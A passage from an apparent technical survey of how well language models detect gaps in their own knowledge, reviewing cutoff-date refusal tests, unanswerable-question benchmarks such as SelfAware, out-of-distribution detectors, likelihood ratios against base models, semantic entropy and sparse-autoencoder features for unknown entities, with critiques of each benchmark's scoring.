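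Written answers also show what a model does when it lacks the answer but doesn't refuse to respond. In June 2022, GPT-3 answered "18 and up" to a quiz question about which age group could now get Covid vaccines in the US. This had once been correct, but the news that week was about children under five. In July, it named Greece instead of Sri Lanka as the country that had just declared itself bankrupt. Both answers would seem plausible to a reader who had missed the news.

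A model can infer some events after its training cutoff, so the ideal refusal rate on new questions is below 100%. *DecodingTrust* expects a high rate but allows for some correct answers. However, it cannot distinguish a sound inference from a lucky guess, and both lower the refusal rate just as a fabrication does.

### What a date gives away

A sample question in *DecodingTrust* begins "Today is 2021/01/22". If the 2023 questions carried dates in the same form, a chatbot could refuse them all by comparing the date with its cutoff, without checking whether it knew about the events. A one-line program could do the same. GPT-4's 73% might then be the result of its developers teaching it when its training data ended. That would be useful to users, but it would be little evidence that GPT-4 can detect a gap in its knowledge.

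Including the date in a prompt can also change a model's answers. Kasai and colleagues tested GPT-3 on six weeks of questions with and without the date, again with no documents to read. Adding the date lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 45.8% to 39.7%. They suspect that a date absent from the training data made the prompt itself out-of-distribution.

It is hard to tell from refusals alone whether chatbots decline questions because of an event's date. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMLagBench* that a model may decline questions about events after its declared cutoff even though developers trained it on later text. Their test asked models 1,713 open-ended questions about news from 2021 to 2025, and models had to give a short answer to each or write "I don't know". A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score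 dropped abruptly.

| Model | Cutoff its developer declares | Cutoff from the scores | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2024 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 28.7%, then 46.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | September 2023 | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.4% | 12.6% |

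Two of these models give some evidence against a simple date rule. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023, a year too early, but it still answered questions about 2024, mostly correctly. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 but attempted nearly all the questions about the following two years. Neither model can have been applying the date it reported. They may have learned a different date that they don't report, or they may have detected that they had no answer to recall. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

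Adding a date to a question can also reveal knowledge that the undated question misses. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests 16 current models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many places into others. Twelve of the models gave only the outdated answer for at least 89% of the places when the prompt had no date. The other four did so for 6% to 70% of the places, and adding a date after the reform lowered their range to 0% to 38%. The paper warns that testing with undated questions would class most models that know of the reform as outdated, when they are giving an old answer by default.

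### A cutoff is not one date

The test also assumes that a model learned what happened before its cutoff. *DecodingTrust* defends this assumption on the grounds that several major news outlets would have covered the events in the 2020 questions. It also leaves a wide margin around GPT-4's cutoff, with the old questions ending nine months before it and the new ones beginning more than a year after. Tests that sample closer to the declared date are less reliable.

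*Dated Data* (2024) finds that a model's knowledge of particular sources often ends at a very different date from the cutoff its developer reports. One cause is that new copies of the web contain a lot of old text. Another is that developers fail to remove all the duplicates from their training data, so old versions of a page can outnumber the current one. Glockner and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell sharply on questions from around March 2023, although its reported cutoff was December 2023.

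The decline can be gradual. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 out of 2 until February 2023, 0.93 for nearly two years after that, and 0.05 from December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its first round of training ended in early 2023 and that later rounds added a limited amount of newer text. A tester who treated everything before January 2025 as known would penalize the model for refusing 47% of the questions from the middle period, although many of those refusals may have been correct.

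The same doubt applies to the 15% of 2020 questions that GPT-4 refused. Without a second run like Pan and colleagues', nobody can tell which refusals were mistakes. On its own, the cutoff test compares two groups of questions that differ in how many answers a model is likely to know, and the label on any single question may be wrong.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Another way to obtain questions a model cannot know is to choose ones that have no definite answer. An earlier collection of this kind had only 23 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a much larger one called SelfAware. They took 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and kept the 1,032 that three annotators, working separately, all judged unanswerable. A sample of 100 fell into five groups:

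| Why there is no answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on personal preference | 27% | Whether you would rather visit space or the deep sea |
| Scientists don't agree | 25% | Whether there is alien life |
| It is philosophical | 23% | "How come god was born from nothingness?" |
| It requires imagining the future | 15% | "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" |
| It has too many variables | 10% | How long $24 lasts someone who spends $3 or $5 a week |

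They also added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing collections, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They used a program to pick the questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

Yin and colleagues graded the replies automatically. They gathered 16 sentences that express uncertainty, such as "The answer is unknown" and "It is difficult to predict". A program converted these sentences and short pieces of each reply into vectors, and counted the reply as uncertain if any piece had a similarity above 0.75 to any of the sentences. In a check on 100 replies, this rule produced no false positives and identified 85% of the uncertain ones. The sentences came from GPT-3 and related models, so the rule may miss the phrasing of other models. It can also penalise a good reply, because the best answer to the question about the $24 is probably "eight weeks at $3, or nearly five at $5", which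 doesn't sound uncertain.

The score is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the questions treated as unanswerable that really are unanswerable, and recall is the share of all the unanswerable questions that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Calling every question in SelfAware unanswerable would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 31% and an F1 of 47%. Across the 20 models, F1 rose with model size and with training to follow instructions. Among models given instructions but no solved examples, GPT-4 had the highest F1, 75.47% on a random sample of 100 questions. Two volunteers averaged 84.93% on 100 questions.

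The human figure does not support a clear human lead over GPT-4. The precision and recall that Yin and colleagues report for each volunteer are possible only if 69 of the 100 questions were positive cases. A random sample of SelfAware should contain about 31 unanswerable questions and 69 answerable ones, so the calculation may have treated the answerable questions as the positive class by mistake. If it did, the volunteers' F1 for spotting unanswerable questions was about 72% and 76%, roughly level with GPT-4. If the sample really had 69 unanswerable questions, calling every question unanswerable would have given an F1 of 82%.

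### One label for every model

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that SelfAware does not test self-knowledge. One of its unanswerable questions is "Do you like to go to the mountains?", and the label is the same for a model of any size or a person, however much they know about mountains. A model could use reading comprehension to separate such questions from factual ones and get every label right without being able to assess its own knowledge.

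Seo and colleagues turn this into a general way of looking at such tests. When a model reads a question, its internal state holds information about the question, such as its subject and format, and information about the model, such as whether it has the relevant fact. They estimate the contribution of self-knowledge by subtraction:

contribution of self-knowledge ≈ performance with both kinds of information − performance with question information alone

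A detector can get a perfect score on SelfAware using only information in the questions, so the score need not reflect any self-knowledge in the model. Ordinary factual tests have milder versions of this problem. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a detector can do well by flagging every history question. In the cutoff test, a detector can use the date in the same way.

Wording may also help a model tell the two kinds of question apart. The unanswerable questions come from websites where anyone can ask anything, and the answerable ones come from trivia and reading-comprehension collections. Choosing answerable questions of similar meaning reduces the difference in subject, but phrases like "would you rather" can still give the unanswerable ones away. Kamath and colleagues got weak results on unanswerable questions without such clues. Theirs was a reading task, but the results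 are still a reason to check how much of a SelfAware score comes from style.

I think the more damaging problem is on the answerable side.

Yin and colleagues reasoned that models should be able to answer the answerable questions because Wikipedia contains the answers, yet GPT-4 got only 42.64% of them right. Saying "I don't know" to any of the rest counts as a false alarm. A version of GPT-4 that caught every unanswerable question and also declined exactly those answerable ones it would have got wrong would have a precision of about 44% and an F1 of about 61%, well below the 75% F1 that the real GPT-4 scored. Some of GPT-4's errors may come from strict grading, or from SQuAD questions that make little sense without their passage, but a model would still lose points for declining answerable questions it would get wrong.

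Recognising that a question has no settled answer keeps a chatbot from presenting an opinion as a fact, and SelfAware is still used to test this skill. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so its score doesn't count refusals of answerable ones. Some researchers in 2026 instead labelled questions separately for each model.

### Requests beyond a chatbot's tools

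*TrustLLM* (2024), an assessment of 16 models, includes a task it calls OOD detection. It defines the term to cover both information newer than the training data and requests beyond a model's abilities, such as processing an image. The requests come mostly from ToolE, a collection of queries that call for an external tool. The researchers drew 520 of these queries at random, and two people kept only those a language model could not fulfil. They then added 40 of their own, such as "What time is it now?"

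The only measure is the share of requests a model refuses, as judged by a separate text classifier. GPT-4 refused 80.5%, ChatGPT 69.7% and the largest Vicuna model 68.5%. Refusals in the Vicuna family rose with model size, starting from 49%. Three sizes of Llama 2 refused between 43% and 47%. PaLM 2 refused 10.4% and Baichuan-13B 0.4%.

A chatbot that refused everything would score 100%, because the task has no requests that a model should fulfil. Some requests are also poor examples of unfamiliar questions. People constantly ask what time it is, so the question must appear often in the training text. One published example asks for waterfront restaurants in Sydney, and a model could reasonably name a few from memory. Another asks for earlier feedback as a PDF. A chatbot should refuse that request only if its developer hasn't given it a tool for making PDFs, and adding one would make refusing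 a mistake without changing what the model had learned.

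## 2023 to 2026: standard detectors applied to large language models

Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023. Researchers could inspect them, unlike OpenAI's chatbots, so they could apply detectors developed earlier for classifiers to models with tens of billions of parameters. Most of these experiments treat texts from one narrow task as in-distribution.

### Far and near topics

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* tested four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. In the easier tests, the in-distribution texts were film reviews or newsgroup posts, and the out-of-distribution texts came from unrelated collections and included questions such as "Who was the first American in space?" In the harder tests, every text was a request to a banking or travel assistant. Half of the request types counted as in-distribution and the other half as out-of-distribution, so a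 detector might have to accept requests to transfer money and flag requests for an account balance.

They compared four detectors. The maximum-probability baseline needs a list of classes, so they used the probabilities of the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive". The energy score uses the same raw scores but skips the softmax:

energy = log( sum of exp(raw score) over the classes )

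Energy keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which the softmax discards. Raw scores of 12 and 9 give an energy of about 12, and scores of −5 and −8 give about −5. The other two detectors, Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity, use the embedding of the text's last token. Cosine similarity compares the direction of this embedding with the directions of familiar examples and ignores vector length.

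These are the AUROCs before any fine-tuning:

| Familiar texts | Model size | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Maximum probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7 billion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Newsgroup posts | 7 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Banking requests | 7 billion | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Banking requests | 65 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Travel requests | 7 billion | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
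| Travel requests | 65 billion | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The probability-based scores did badly because a model without fine-tuning is unlikely to start its output with a class name. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the familiar task raised them to between 0.93 and 0.97. It also raised the cosine score on banking requests from 0.89 to 0.96, level with the largest model without fine-tuning.

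Larger models did better on the neighbouring topics, but the gains were uneven. On banking requests, the score for cosine similarity rose only two points between 7 and 30 billion parameters, then nearly five more at 65 billion. On travel requests, the false-positive rate at 95% detection fell from 74% for the smallest model to 8% for the largest.

Cosine similarity needed very few examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest model on one example per class, and gave the detectors equally few, cosine similarity had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on all four tasks. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.5, because the spread of a class can't be estimated from one example. With so little training, the model classified only 53.5% of film reviews correctly (guessing gives about 50%), but cosine similarity still separated the reviews from foreign texts with an AUROC of 0.95. A system that used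 it to decide what to answer would have accepted most reviews and got nearly half of them wrong.

The paper explains the success of cosine similarity by how widely LLaMA's embeddings spread. It measures this with a quantity called anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different sentences:

anisotropy = | sum of cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j | / (n² − n)

If the average cosine similarity between sentence embeddings is close to 1, they point in nearly the same direction, and direction is a poor way to tell texts apart. The average was 0.999 for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which corresponds to an angle of less than 3 degrees between typical sentences. For LLaMA-7B it was between 0.47 and 0.55, or roughly 60 degrees. The paper calls LLaMA's embeddings isotropic, meaning evenly spread in all directions, but a perfectly even spread would give an average near 0.

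The narrow cone of RoBERTa's embeddings is probably only part of the explanation. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa also scored 0.998 with cosine similarity when newsgroup posts were the familiar texts. A detector only has to rank texts, and small differences in angle can be enough for that. After fine-tuning on banking requests, RoBERTa trailed LLaMA-7B by 17 points with cosine similarity and by 14 with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by its spread, so a narrow cone should affect it much less. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from LLaMA's better representation of meaning. Unlike LLaMA, RoBERTa tended to treat "what are my bills this month" as a question about an account balance.

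### Comparing a specialist with its base model

Zhang and colleagues used a property that most specialist models share: the general model they came from is usually still available. Their method starts from a result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose a detector may wrongly flag a fixed share of familiar texts. The lemma proves that it catches the most foreign texts if it ranks every text x by the ratio

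S(x) = p_foreign(x) / p_familiar(x)

where the two terms are the probabilities of the text under the foreign and the familiar distributions. The fine-tuned model estimates the lower term, since training taught it to give high probability to texts from its field. Nobody knows the upper term, because foreign texts could be anything. Zhang and colleagues put the base model there, on the reasoning that it has learned something close to the whole of human language:

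S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

log S(x) = sum over tokens of [ log p_base(token) − log p_fine-tuned(token) ]

Say a law model scores a 20-token contract clause and a 10-token recipe. The base model gives every token a probability of 0.2, while the law model gives each token 0.3 in the clause and 0.15 in the recipe. The ratio of the base model's probability to the law model's is (0.2/0.3)²⁰, or about 0.0003, for the clause and (0.2/0.15)¹⁰, or about 18, for the recipe, so it correctly flags the recipe as out-of-distribution. The law model's probability alone would rank the two texts in the wrong order. The recipe's probability, 0.15¹⁰, is about 165 times the clause's, 0.3²⁰, simply because the recipe is shorter.

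The length effect was extreme in one of the experiments, which used newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and sentences from film reviews as the foreign ones. The raw probability from Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008, because nearly every short sentence was more probable than nearly every long post. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same texts. On requests to digital assistants, where the familiar and foreign requests came from the same broad domain, the ratio's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99.

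Putting the base model in the numerator assumes that foreign text is ordinary language. This was a bad assumption for spam text messages, whose senders often misspell words to get past filters. On these messages, the ratio scored 0.87 and the raw probability 0.96. On a collection of Enron emails, the ratio scored 0.99 and the raw probability 0.72. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022), Zhang and Wischik had defended likelihood ratios as principled and not just a repair for raw probability. The lemma supports their view, but it guarantees the best ranking only if both distributions are correct.

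### Law, medicine and general questions

For chatbots, Zhang and colleagues expected the question alone to be too short to judge. They therefore let the specialist write an answer, and calculated four ratios from the question q and the answer a:

- question: p_base(q) / p_fine-tuned(q)
- answer, read without the question: p_base(a) / p_fine-tuned(a)
- both together: p_base(q, a) / p_fine-tuned(q, a)
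- answer given the question: p_base(a | q) / p_fine-tuned(a | q)

This approach assumes that a model specialized in one domain often answers questions from outside it strangely. When asked "Who offered Issac his daughter?", the math model MetaMath-7B repeated that Issac's daughter "is a person who is not Issac's mother" until it reached its length limit. Such an answer should look unusual even if the question looks ordinary.

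The familiar questions came from test sets in law and medicine. The foreign ones came from SQuAD 2.0 and BoolQ, which ask about general knowledge, and PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. These are the AUROCs for detecting the foreign questions:

| Specialist | Foreign questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
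| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Medicine | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Medicine | BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Medicine | PIQA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The answer score beat the others for the law model but not for the medicine model or MetaMath, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. For the medicine model, the question score was better on all three sets, and for MetaMath, the score for the answer given the question was always better than the score for the answer alone.

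The law model's 0.25 is far below chance, meaning that general questions systematically looked more familiar than legal ones. The shortness of questions can't fully explain this. One likely reason is that developers often train a chat model to predict only the answers, so nothing in the training raises the probability of questions from its field. Length can then magnify a small disadvantage. If the law model gives each token of a 300-token legal prompt a probability 1% lower than the base model does, the ratio is about 20. With the same disadvantage per token, a 10-token trivia question has a ratio of only 1.1, so it looks more familiar than the legal prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

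The answers have less of this problem because the law model wrote them, presumably in legal language when the question was legal. In medicine, the questions came from PubMedQA, which bases them on the titles of research papers. The questions' technical terms probably identified the subject before the model answered.

The last column has a mathematical problem. If the fine-tuned model samples an answer from its own distribution, then

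average of log[ p_base(a | q) / p_fine-tuned(a | q) ] = −KL ≤ 0

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' distributions over answers are. The average can never be positive, even for a foreign question. The score is lowest, and the question looks most familiar, where fine-tuning changed the model's answers most. For the law model, that seems to have been on everyday physical tasks, where the AUROC was 0.0045.

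Even when the ratio works, it detects a change of subject, not a missing fact. Suppose a lawyer asks the law model about a real but obscure ruling. If the question and the reply are both in ordinary legal language, the ratio can accept them whether or not the ruling appeared in the training data, because the formula does not include the correct answer. A question about an invented legal term, of the kind testers used in 2026, could pass for the same reason. The ratio could also flag a question about the capital of France, which the law model can almost certainly answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide whether to send a question to the specialist or to a general model, which is sensible because it only requires recognising the subject.

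### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues think that better scores cannot solve the problem. They object to scores based on probability because these do not distinguish inputs whose label is uncertain from inputs unlike the training data. They also object to scores based on distance, which detect inputs with unusual features (the numbers in the network's last hidden layer), because training does not encourage a network to learn features that its task does not need.

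They demonstrated this with a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.54. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

To find out how much of this error was unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and foreign images. A real detector never has both in advance. Even with features from the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on foreign images chosen to resemble ImageNet. Real detectors scored even lower, mostly because they could not identify which features mattered. Restricting Mahalanobis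 distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the useful directions were different for each foreign collection, and choosing them for one made detection of others worse.

An image experiment by Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, suggests that the oracle partly learns to recognise a particular collection. They fitted linear detectors to the features of ImageNet models, using examples of foreign images. The average AUROC was 0.989 when the test images came from the same foreign collections and 0.917 when they came from a new one. With CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score fitted without foreign images. The oracle's remaining errors show a limit on linear detectors, but some of its lead over real detectors is probably unattainable for any detector that has to work on new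 material.

Li and colleagues also reject the usual remedies:

- Training several networks and measuring their disagreement. With unlimited familiar data the networks would agree completely, although foreign inputs would still exist.
- Adding an "anything else" class. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers applied it correctly to bottles and cans, but not to hamsters and mice.
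- Training the network to be unsure about sample foreign images. This improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10%.

Estimating the probability of the input does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data come from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data from one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far above or below 0. But values far below 0 are almost never foreign, so the best rule is to flag only high values. The AUROC is 0.86 for the perfect model and 0.92 for the one-sided rule. A model centred far below 0 would fit the familiar data badly but also reach 0.92, because it would flag only high values.

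The likelihood ratio also produces the one-sided rule, because it takes the foreign distribution into account. Li and colleagues call for methods that try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and Zhang and colleagues' ratio is one such method. The critique applies much more directly to perplexity than to the ratio. The ratio's weakness is that it depends on a guess about what foreign text looks like, as the misspelled spam showed.

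The critique's main evidence from language is less convincing than its image experiments. BART, a 2019 language model, was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, and reached 96.3% accuracy on familiar pairs. A threshold on its probability scores that accepted 95% of those pairs also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from SNLI, another dataset. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so BART may have classified many of its pairs correctly, and accepting those would do no harm. Li and colleagues accept this general point, and say that many applications need models that handle mild shifts in the data rather than detectors that flag them.

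In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to the critique and mostly agrees with it. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than chance, because the test wrongly counted memos as foreign. The model had trained on memos, and the detector's familiar examples included them. Removing memos from both the foreign and familiar examples raised the score to 0.911, so some apparent failures come from faulty tests and are easy to repair. In 19 other settings without this mistake, a classifier that had seen labelled foreign examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. In one of these settings, posts about Apple hardware were foreign to a model trained on other newsgroups, and ordinary detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 while the classifier scored 0.88.

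The conference version of the critique, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), names supervised classifiers in its title, and its argument is strongest for them. A large language model has been trained on text about dogs, cats and airplanes, so it is much less likely to lack the features that distinguish them. But the objection to treating uncertainty about a label as evidence that an input is out of distribution still applies to language models. A model may spread its probability over many next words because many continuations are good, and it may assign high probability to the next word in a false statement.

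### Reusing the scores to find wrong answers

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) used existing out-of-distribution detection scores to predict whether a model's answer was wrong, rather than whether its input was out of distribution. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including arithmetic errors.

Their starting point is that a language model's last layer is a classifier with one class for every token in the vocabulary. At each step the network has computed a feature vector z, and each token v has a weight vector w_v and a constant b_v:

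raw score of v = w_v · z + b_v

The token with the highest raw score is the model's first choice. Liu and colleagues adapted two scores from image classification that describe where z lies relative to these weight vectors. Both take little computation and need no extra training.

The first score, NCI, measures how closely z points towards the weight vector of the top token:

NCI = w_top · (z − μ) / |z − μ|

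Here μ is the average feature vector over the training data, which only the developer can compute. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the raw scores of all tokens are as equal as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B the constants b_v are all zero, so this point is the origin, and NCI reduces to the top raw score divided by the length of z.

The other score, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before a different token c became the first choice. The distance to the boundary between the top token and c is

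D(c) = (raw score of top − raw score of c) / |w_top − w_c|

fDBD = average of D(c) / |z − μ| over the k strongest alternatives

Suppose two alternative tokens both have logits 3 below the top token's, so the softmax gives them the same probability. If the weight vector of the first is 1.5 away from the top token's, its boundary is at a distance of 2. If the weight vector of the second is 6 away, its boundary is at a distance of only 0.5, and a small change in z would switch the prediction to it. For either score, Liu and colleagues average over all the tokens of a response, and a low average suggests a wrong answer.

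Liu and colleagues used CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, for their case study. One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure (a bank). Llama-3.2-3B wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. Perplexity separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.632. NCI scored 0.661, and fDBD scored 0.692 with the 1,000 strongest alternatives. Changing the number of alternatives had little effect on fDBD, which scored between 0.68 and 0.69 for every choice from one token to the whole vocabulary. The substitute for μ made more difference. When they instead used an average calculated from CSQA's own training questions, NCI dropped to 0.628, slightly below perplexity.

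They repeated the comparison with larger models and with two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA:

| Model | Questions | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSQA | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AQuA | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CSQA | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
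| Qwen-2.5-7B | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Qwen-3-32B | CSQA | 0.584 | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Qwen-3-32B | GSM8K | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| Qwen-3-32B | AQuA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.654 |

fDBD beat perplexity every time, and the lead held when the model sampled its words with some randomness. Both scores also did better than perplexity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with about 0.68 against 0.64. They added only about 2% to the time per token. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) did no better than chance with the small Llama model, but reached 0.68 on CSQA with Qwen-2.5-7B.

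The gains are real but modest. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so differences of a point or two there mean little. The maximum-probability baseline is also stronger than perplexity, and in the case study it scored 0.660, practically the same as NCI. An AUROC of 0.69 means a wrong response outscores a right one in about three of ten pairs, which is too often for a system to rely on the score alone.

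Li and colleagues' objection is weaker here because NCI and fDBD measure how confident the model was in its words. That confidence is a poor test of whether a question is out of distribution, but a reasonable clue to whether an answer is wrong. Both detectors would still miss wrong answers given confidently. Many of the errors in these tests are also failures of reasoning, such as miscounting eggs in a word problem, rather than gaps in knowledge.

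Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on questions like those in TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long, leaving little to average over. These short factual questions are also where a wrong answer most clearly means that the model lacks a fact.

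## 2024 to 2026: the search for a signal of ignorance inside the model

A short answer gives a detector few words to score, but a tester can repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. Answers with different wording may mean the same thing, so counting differences in wording overstates a model's uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the answers by meaning.

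### Disagreement between answers

Their method looks for confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, then answer "KRAS G12D" on the next run. The answers differ only because of randomness in how the model generates text.

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to each question. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The score is the entropy over the groups:

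semantic entropy = − sum over meanings of p(meaning) × log p(meaning)

Here p(meaning) is the total probability that the model gave to the answers in a group, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. A simpler version uses each group's share of the ten answers. It works about as well and doesn't need the model's probabilities. With ten answers it gives:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
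|---|---|
| The right answer, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Two different answers, five times each | 0.69 |
| Four different answers, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0 |

If every wording counted as a separate answer, the first row would also score 2.30. But the grouping can go wrong. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

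The tests covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). Longer texts need an extra step, so the researchers broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer those questions again. Semantic entropy also beat P(True) on these claims, although P(True) was slightly ahead after the researchers dropped the fifth of the claims that each method scored as most doubtful.

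The method misses the kind of error in the last row of the table. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it on every run, so its semantic entropy will be as low as for a fact it knows. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and regard such errors as a different problem. They also left out the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 because, they argue, questions designed to induce mistakes don't in practice produce arbitrary answers. Their 0.790 is therefore evidence about gaps in ordinary factual knowledge but provides little evidence about flawed questions.

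Semantic entropy has a practical advantage on new kinds of questions because it needs no training examples. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a simple classifier similar to P(IK). The classifier used the model's final activations to predict whether the model had answered correctly. It worked well on the question collection it was trained on but did worse on others, as P(IK) had.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that language models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". The disagreement among a model's answers appears only when an outside program compares ten runs, and a model writing one answer has no access to the other nine. A model can decline on its own only if something in its activations differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't.

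### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for that difference at the point where a model has just read a name. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild another model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each a is the strength of that direction on the current token. Most of these strengths are zero. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable subject or property.

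The names came from Wikidata and belonged to basketball players, films, cities and songs. The researchers asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for several facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. For every feature they then calculated

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

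and the reverse for features that respond to known names. A feature active on 70% of unknown songs and 10% of known songs would score 60 points for songs. To avoid features that recognise only, say, obscure songs, they took each feature's worst score across the four kinds of name and kept the feature whose worst score was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers.

The chosen unknown-name feature in the smaller model activates on "Michael Joordan", a film called *20 Angry Men* and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The known-name feature activates on the real versions. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the models on the titles of 283 songs released after the training cutoff, which should not have been in their training data. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often, although some of the titles may match older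 text.

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed them in the chat version of Gemma 2 and counted refusals on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature to the activations raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four kinds of name in the 2-billion-parameter model. Adding the known-name feature lowered refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about a non-existent player it had declined to discuss. The researchers also edited the weights so that no layer could write in the direction of the unknown-name feature, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

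The weight edit is better evidence than the added features. To get nearly 100% refusals, Ferrando and colleagues had to push the activations by about twice their usual size, which can have effects other than refusal. For example, when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin. A moderate push produced the reply that it had no access to such information, and a stronger one produced the claim that Barnhorst was a professional soccer player, although the list contained only basketball players. The weight edit adds nothing to the activations, and it shows that the model's ordinary refusals depend on this direction.

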